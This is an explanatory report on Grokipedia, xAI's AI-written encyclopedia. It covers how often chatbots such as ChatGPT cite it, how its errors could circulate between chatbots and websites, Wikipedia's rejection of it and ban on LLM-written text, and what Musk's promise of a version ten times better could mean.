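When a chatbot answers a question from what it learned in training, it usually gives no source. If it searches the web instead, it runs one or more queries based on the question, reads some of the results, and writes an answer with links to the pages it used. It will cite Grokipedia only if the search returns a Grokipedia page and the chatbot uses it.

ChatGPT relies heavily on Google's results, according to Peec AI, a company that monitors chatbots' sources. This may be why Grokipedia's fall in Google spread to chatbots. Peec AI's *The real risk of AI-generated content* reports that Grokipedia's visibility score in ChatGPT fell from nearly 6% in January to below 1% while its Google rankings were falling. Its score in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, fell from about 5% to below 1%. The timing fits this explanation, although OpenAI could also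 have changed its own filters.

*The Guardian* tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, in January 2026. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that the model cited Grokipedia nine times in response to more than a dozen questions, and that Gizmodo got similar results. The model cited Grokipedia on fairly obscure subjects. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions the historian Richard Evans and the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell. According to The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*, the model did not cite Grokipedia on well-known controversies such as HIV/AIDS, the January 6 riot, or media bias against Donald Trump.

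OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources, filters out links associated with severe harms, and shows readers which sources it used. Journalists picked the questions, so the nine citations don't measure how often ordinary users see one, but the pattern of citations is more informative. Thousands of pages cover January 6, while Grokipedia may have one of the few detailed pages on an Iranian phone company. Readers are also least able to spot mistakes on obscure subjects like this.

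### Counting the citations

Ahrefs has published the largest counts. In January, it found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in about 263,000 of its answers to 13.6 million prompts (1.9%) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (21%). beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes these figures from The Verge. Other tools cited Grokipedia much less. Storyboard18 lists about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft Copilot, 567 from AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) and two from Perplexity.

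In March, Law counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of 1 to 70. He used Brand Radar, an Ahrefs database of six AI tools' answers to millions of prompts. Wikipedia's lead is larger than in the January figures partly because those covered only ChatGPT, while Wikipedia gets most of its citations from AI Mode and AI Overviews.

Law's total covers only Ahrefs' collection of prompts, so it doesn't show how many people saw Grokipedia cited. The marketing firm Profound, using a different collection, estimated in January that Grokipedia made up only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. Some of the difference arises because one answer can contain many citations. If each answer had 15 citations, appearing once in 1.9% of answers would amount to about 0.13% of citations, still at least six times Profound's estimate. Part of the remaining difference may be that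 Ahrefs' prompts include more of the factual questions an encyclopedia can answer.

Grokipedia did better with chatbots than with people using search engines. Wikipedia had 1,615 times Grokipedia's search traffic but only 70 times its AI citations. Law suggests that Grokipedia is a new kind of wiki, written by AI for AI to read. A simpler explanation is that Grokipedia ranked about 41st on average in Google's results. Few people scroll that far, but a program can easily read that many results.

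Jim Yu, who runs the analytics company BrightEdge, told The Verge that AI Overviews usually list Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first sources.

No newer count on this scale appears to exist, and March's is probably out of date because Grokipedia has declined and ChatGPT's choice of sources can change overnight. Lawfare reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations collapsed to under 1% on 14 August 2026, for reasons nobody outside OpenAI knows.

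### How an error could go round in a circle

Suppose Grokipedia says that a small-town mayor was born in 1957, when the real year was 1961. The mistake could spread like this:

1. Someone asks a chatbot when the mayor was born. Few pages mention it, so the chatbot finds Grokipedia and answers "1957", with a link.
2. A writer for a local website copies the year from the answer and leaves out the link.
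3. Someone else asks a chatbot, which now finds two pages that agree.
4. Grok, while updating the mayor's article, finds the local website and cites it as the source for 1957.
5. AI companies use both pages to train new models, which may then give the wrong year without searching at all.

When one page copies another, their agreement can falsely confirm an error. If two pages each have a 5% chance of getting the year wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, if their writers worked independently, but still 5% if one copied the other. A reader or model that sees both pages has no easy way to distinguish these cases.

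Researchers and journalists have observed parts of this route, finding that Grokipedia contains errors and that chatbots cite it. The answers about Evans are worrying because he had already found several false statements in his Grokipedia entry. Some sourcing is also circular within Grok's own output, since Grokipedia 0.1 cited conversations with the Grok chatbot and version 0.2 sometimes cited Grokipedia.

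Nobody seems to have traced a Grokipedia error through a chatbot to another website and back, but something similar has happened with other sources. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* reports that Perplexity told Lily Ray, a search specialist, about a nonexistent Google update from September 2025. Perplexity cited two AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs.

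The marketing company Graphite simulated further rounds by having a model answer questions from real web pages, turning the answers into new articles, and using those articles as sources for the next round. The answers began to shift as this was repeated. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) cautions that the simulation doesn't show that this happens on the real web, and that Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject.

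The last step, through training, is the most speculative. A model retaining an error such as a wrong birth year seems much more likely than the general model collapse some people fear. A 2024 study found that models trained repeatedly on other models' output get worse, losing rare information first, but AI companies can filter their training data and mix in human writing, and models have improved greatly since 2024. Grok may be the model most exposed to these risks, since Musk's original idea was to rewrite sources such as Wikipedia for its training.

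There is no good evidence for the speculation, mentioned by Gizmodo, that Grokipedia exists to "poison the well" for future models. Taha Yasseri has a concern that doesn't depend on such a plan. In comments reported by Trinity College Dublin, he warned that citing Grokipedia could reinforce its errors and biases because "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

### Why Wikipedia's editors won't cite it

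Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia in late 2025, which means they should normally avoid citing it. Their reasons, according to The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares ‘Grokipedia’ an Unreliable Source*, were that text from language models is unreliable, that citing Grokipedia risks circular sourcing, and that it may pose copyright problems.

Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia, so citing it in a Wikipedia article could mean using Wikipedia to support itself. Wikipedia's editors also reject Wikipedia itself as a source, for the same reason. This concern would apply even if Grokipedia were excellent. The editors' decision not to accept Grokipedia as a source is therefore sensible, but it isn't an independent finding that Grokipedia is the worse encyclopedia, and the editors write for its competitor.

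It also blocks only direct citations of Grokipedia. An editor who cites the local website for the mayor's birth year will still bring Grokipedia's mistake into Wikipedia without knowing where it came from.

### What popularity says about quality

Wikipedia's much higher traffic is weak evidence that its articles are better. In March 2026, other websites had about 880 million links to Wikipedia and 1.4 million to Grokipedia, according to Law. Links help a page rank in Google, and Wikipedia has been collecting them since 2001. Most people who click on a Wikipedia result have probably never compared it with Grokipedia's article. The LSE Impact Blog lists earlier challengers, including Microsoft's Encarta and Google's Knol, and most had limited success whatever their merits.

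Wikipedia is losing readers too, but not because of Grokipedia. Similarweb estimates that its number of visitors fell by 23% in the three years to March 2025, before Musk had announced a rival. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, the monthly traffic Wikipedia lost was about equal to that of Microsoft.com, then the 29th most visited site in the world. AI citations are not evidence of quality, because a search engine can rank a page highly without anyone having checked its facts.

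The drop from 460,000 visits to 35,000 is slightly more informative about Musk's claim, because it happened while version 0.1 was online and many of the people who stayed away had just tried it. If they had found it clearly better than Wikipedia, more of them would probably have come back. But a famous owner and heavy news coverage attract many visitors who only want a quick look, and even someone who liked the site might not have needed an encyclopedia again within two weeks.

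## What became of the version that would be ten times better?

Version 1.0 had not appeared by early December 2026, thirteen months after Musk promised it. The newest version of Grokipedia was 0.3. Musk doesn't seem to have given a date for 1.0 or explained what standard it would have to meet.

The only deadline Musk set was for a narrower goal. According to the technology site Condia, he wanted Grok to stop using Wikipedia pages as sources by the end of 2025. Grokipedia's citations nearly met that goal at launch, when only about one in 100,000 linked to Wikipedia or its sister sites. But more than half of the articles in version 0.1 were adapted from Wikipedia's text, and a year later the site still had a separate licence for such articles.

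### Three releases

xAI released version 0.1 on 27 October 2025, version 0.2 on 21 November 2025 and version 0.3 on 30 September 2026. The first gap was 25 days and the second was 313. If xAI kept up that average pace and went through every tenth, 1.0 would arrive around the end of 2029, but software makers often skip numbers, so this is hardly a forecast.

Version 0.2 mainly changed the editing system. Readers could now see whether Grok had accepted their suggestions and why, and a small panel showed the names of recently edited articles.

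Version 0.3 mainly changed the site's appearance. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a new logo, a new home page and a new page for live edits. The old home page had little more than a logo and a search box. The new one has featured articles shown as rotating books, a bookshelf of the most-read articles and a list of recent edits. On the article pages, xAI tidied the fact boxes and reduced the line spacing, but the style of the text was largely unchanged. Fear (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia gets a swanky upgrade*, covered the release as a web-design story and asked whether the looks outweighed the facts. Camestros Felapton complained about the remaining errors and added that at least the logo's typeface had changed.

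The redesign has some value. Visitors to the old home page had to know what they wanted to look up, and the live-edits page replaces a public feed that had broken by early March. But Grok had resumed updating articles shortly before the new design appeared, so it is not clear whether version 0.3 made the articles more current that autumn.

### "Long way to go"

By 13 November 2025, Musk had announced that Grokipedia would be renamed Encyclopedia Galactica when it was "good enough (long way to go)", in a post quoted by Open Source For You's *Elon Musk Unveils Open Source ‘Encyclopedia Galactica’ To Replace Grokipedia*. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, where it is the name of a vast store of human knowledge. Daily Kos' *Musk wants to send his racist encyclopedia to Mars* (2025), a hostile article on a left-wing site, quotes his plan to etch copies in stone and send them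 to "the Moon, Mars and beyond".

In a second post, which Soap Central dates to 19 November, Musk set a lower standard for renaming the site. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says Grokipedia Will Be Renamed Encyclopedia Galactica* quotes him as saying the site would get its new name when it was "at least slightly deserving" of it.

Both posts came before version 0.2, so the site that Musk said had a long way to go was the same version 0.1 he had called better than Wikipedia about two weeks earlier. The two claims are consistent, because an encyclopedia could be better than Wikipedia and still fall far short of a record of all human knowledge. Musk also didn't mention Wikipedia in the quoted parts of either post, and he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the original claim. Together, though, his statements imply that Wikipedia isn't even slightly deserving of the name either. That is a harsh view of Wikipedia,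 given that Grokipedia had just copied hundreds of thousands of its articles.

The posts make the original claim less useful as advice. Someone told that 0.1 was better than Wikipedia might reasonably have switched to it, but might have waited if told that it wasn't yet good enough. In December 2026 the site was still called Grokipedia, so by Musk's own test it was not yet even slightly deserving of the grander name, unless he had not got round to changing it.

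### What would ten times better look like?

"10X better" most naturally means ten times better than version 0.1, so a fault that researchers can count would be a tenth as common.

In version 0.1, 5.5% of articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. A tenfold improvement would reduce Grokipedia's figure to 0.55%, so version 1.0 would have to fulfill Musk's promise in full to roughly match Wikipedia on this measure, even though he claimed 0.1 was already better. If he meant ten times better than Wikipedia, the target would be 0.06%, about a 92-fold reduction. Musk could fairly object to this measure, since the blacklist is Wikipedia's own.

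The result is very different for political bias, which Vlahos and colleagues measured using four language models as judges. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles on politicians as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. The Grokipedia articles came from version 0.2, because nobody has run this test on 0.1. A tenfold improvement would bring Grokipedia's figure down to 3.9%, below the lowest that any judge gave either site, which was DeepSeek's 10.3% for Wikipedia. To match Wikipedia, Grokipedia would need to reduce its biased articles by only about a quarter.

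The same promise would therefore mean barely catching up on one measure and taking a huge lead on the other. What the promise means also depends on whether one counts faults or strengths. If 39% of the articles are biased, 61% are neutral, so even a perfect encyclopedia would have only 1.6 times as many neutral articles.

Grokipedia has come closest to a tenfold gain in its number of articles, which is one of the least informative measures of improvement. Version 0.1 had 885,279 articles, and by August 2026 the site had about 5.9 million, or 6.7 times as many.

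Some qualities have a scale on which "ten times better" makes no sense. Articles in version 0.1 had an average reading grade of 14.5, and a tenth of that would be prose for a six-year-old. Letter grades, such as the C that Sanger gave his version 0.1 entry, can't be multiplied by ten either. Other qualities have no natural scale, such as whether an article explains an idea clearly or gives each episode in a person's life the right amount of space. People can judge which of two articles does this better, but not whether it does so ten times better.

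Accuracy can sensibly be measured in errors per 1,000 words, but nobody has done this for version 0.1 on a fair sample. Without that baseline, nobody could show that even a very accurate version 1.0 had a tenth of the errors. The researchers who downloaded 99.8% of version 0.1 published their copy, so experts could still check a random sample of those articles and do the same for version 1.0 when it comes out.

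### Which findings about version 0.1 still hold?

Grokipedia's version numbers don't reliably show what changed. The biggest known change to the text, Grok's mass rewrite of 14 March 2026, happened during version 0.2 and didn't get a new number. Twelve days later, Vlahos and colleagues downloaded the articles they studied and found that those on politicians were 58% shorter than in version 0.1. The November release, the March rewrite or the edits in between could have caused this.

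The estimates of how much Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia are probably the most out of date. The finding that 56% of articles were adaptations dates from when the site had fewer than 900,000 pages, and nobody seems to have repeated the count. About 5 million of the pages online in August 2026 did not exist then, and Grok had rewritten many of the older ones.

The 5.5% figure for blacklisted sources may also have fallen, even if Grok is no more careful. At version 0.1's rate of about 0.1% per reference, an article with 250 references would have about a 22% chance of citing at least one blacklisted source. If the article shrank by 58% and kept the same number of references per 1,000 words, it would have 105 references, and the chance would fall to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁵, or about 10%. Researchers conducting a new study could mistake this effect of shorter articles for better judgement by Grok.

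Other findings seem to have survived. The share of academic works among Grokipedia's citations hardly changed between November 2025 and September 2026. Republicans' biographies leaned as far to the right of Wikipedia's in November 2026 as they had in February, so neither the mass rewrite nor version 0.3 changed that slant much. On style, Sanger asked in October 2025 what the site would look like "after a year of iteration" if it was already producing C work. About a year later, Adair gave the writing in his own entry a D, and thought Grok must have learned from too many online résumés and corporate memos. The two graders had different standards and marked different articles, so their grades can't show that the site got worse. But both complained about padding and turgid prose, which is discouraging given how much language models improved that year.

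Several other results have no later measurement. The high reading grade and the gentler introductions for Trump and his allies both come from version 0.1, and either could have changed since.

### Could a stronger Grok fix the faults?

A stronger model should make some of Grokipedia's mistakes less often, such as confusing two people with the same name, inventing a newspaper article or repeating itself.

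But a better model improves only the articles it rechecks. The page that merged the two Bill Adairs was still online in November 2026. A recent version of Grok may have made an elementary mistake, but it seems more likely that none had checked the page, since the autumn updates had missed so many obscure ones. Rechecking 6 million articles once a year would mean checking about 16,000 a day. xAI could probably manage that, as Grok produced almost 900,000 articles for the launch alone, so whether it happens depends largely on how much the company cares about the site.

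Upkeep can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, as in the halt that Lawfare reported, since even a very capable model can't correct articles if nobody is running it.

A stronger model might even make a slant harder to spot. If Charlie Savage is right that Grok's instructions push it to find conservative criticism, a better Grok would find real criticism and quote it correctly. The article would be just as lopsided, but fact-checking wouldn't reveal the slant because the article would contain no false statements.

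There is some evidence that the political slant isn't mainly due to a lack of ability. When Vlahos and colleagues gave Grok 4 a definition of neutrality, it found bias in 480 of the 1,394 Grokipedia articles. xAI would first have to choose a definition of neutrality, but it could then run a similar check on articles before publishing them and revise any that fail.

A stronger model should be better at recognising that Albert Speer is an unreliable witness about himself, but it can't use books it has no access to. The LSE Impact Blog found that version 0.1 cited no printed books or other offline texts. Sanger proposed that Musk pay for access to university libraries, which would probably improve the history articles more than a stronger model would.

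Keeping out the worst websites requires hardly any intelligence, because a short list of banned addresses would be enough. xAI may already have had such a rule. Jason Koebler of 404 Media noticed that some Grokipedia pages contained the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which look like they were left over from Grok working through an instruction. If xAI did tell Grok not to cite Wikipedia, the instruction worked extremely well, and a similar one could have kept out Stormfront.

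### Wikipedia's rules on AI writing

While xAI was handing more of Grokipedia over to Grok, Wikipedia's volunteers were restricting the use of language models. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after editors objected strongly. That August, editors on English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete an article without the usual week of discussion if signs such as invented references made it plain that a language model had written it and no one had reviewed it.

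In March 2026 the English Wikipedia's volunteers went further and banned editors from using language models to generate or rewrite the text of articles. They said such text often breaks Wikipedia's core content rules. Editors may still use a model for basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review each change and the model adds no new content. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias, if they know both languages well enough to check the result. The ban covers only the English edition, since each language's volunteers make their own rules.

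The ban addresses a real weakness. A model can write a paragraph in seconds, but a volunteer needs time to check it, so a few careless contributors could produce more than everyone else could review. The books that ChatGPT invented for German Wikipedia show that this can cause errors even on a small scale. The ban will be hard to enforce because some people naturally write like a chatbot and a careful cheat can edit out the obvious signs. It probably works best against people who paste in text without reading it, who are also the most likely to add false statements.

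The ban also has a drawback, because Wikipedia has many thin articles and a good model could now draft better versions of some of them. The new rule prevents volunteers from copying Grok's improvements into Wikipedia, even though the licence on adapted articles would allow it. They would have to find the sources and write the summary themselves.

Editors can still use AI to find sources, because the ban covers the text of articles and not the research behind it. Adair thinks AI is good at this kind of digging. An editor could ask a model what a short biography leaves out, read the documents it finds, and add the facts that check out, using the editor's own words. This is slower than letting Grok write the article, but at least one person will have read the evidence before the public sees the claim.
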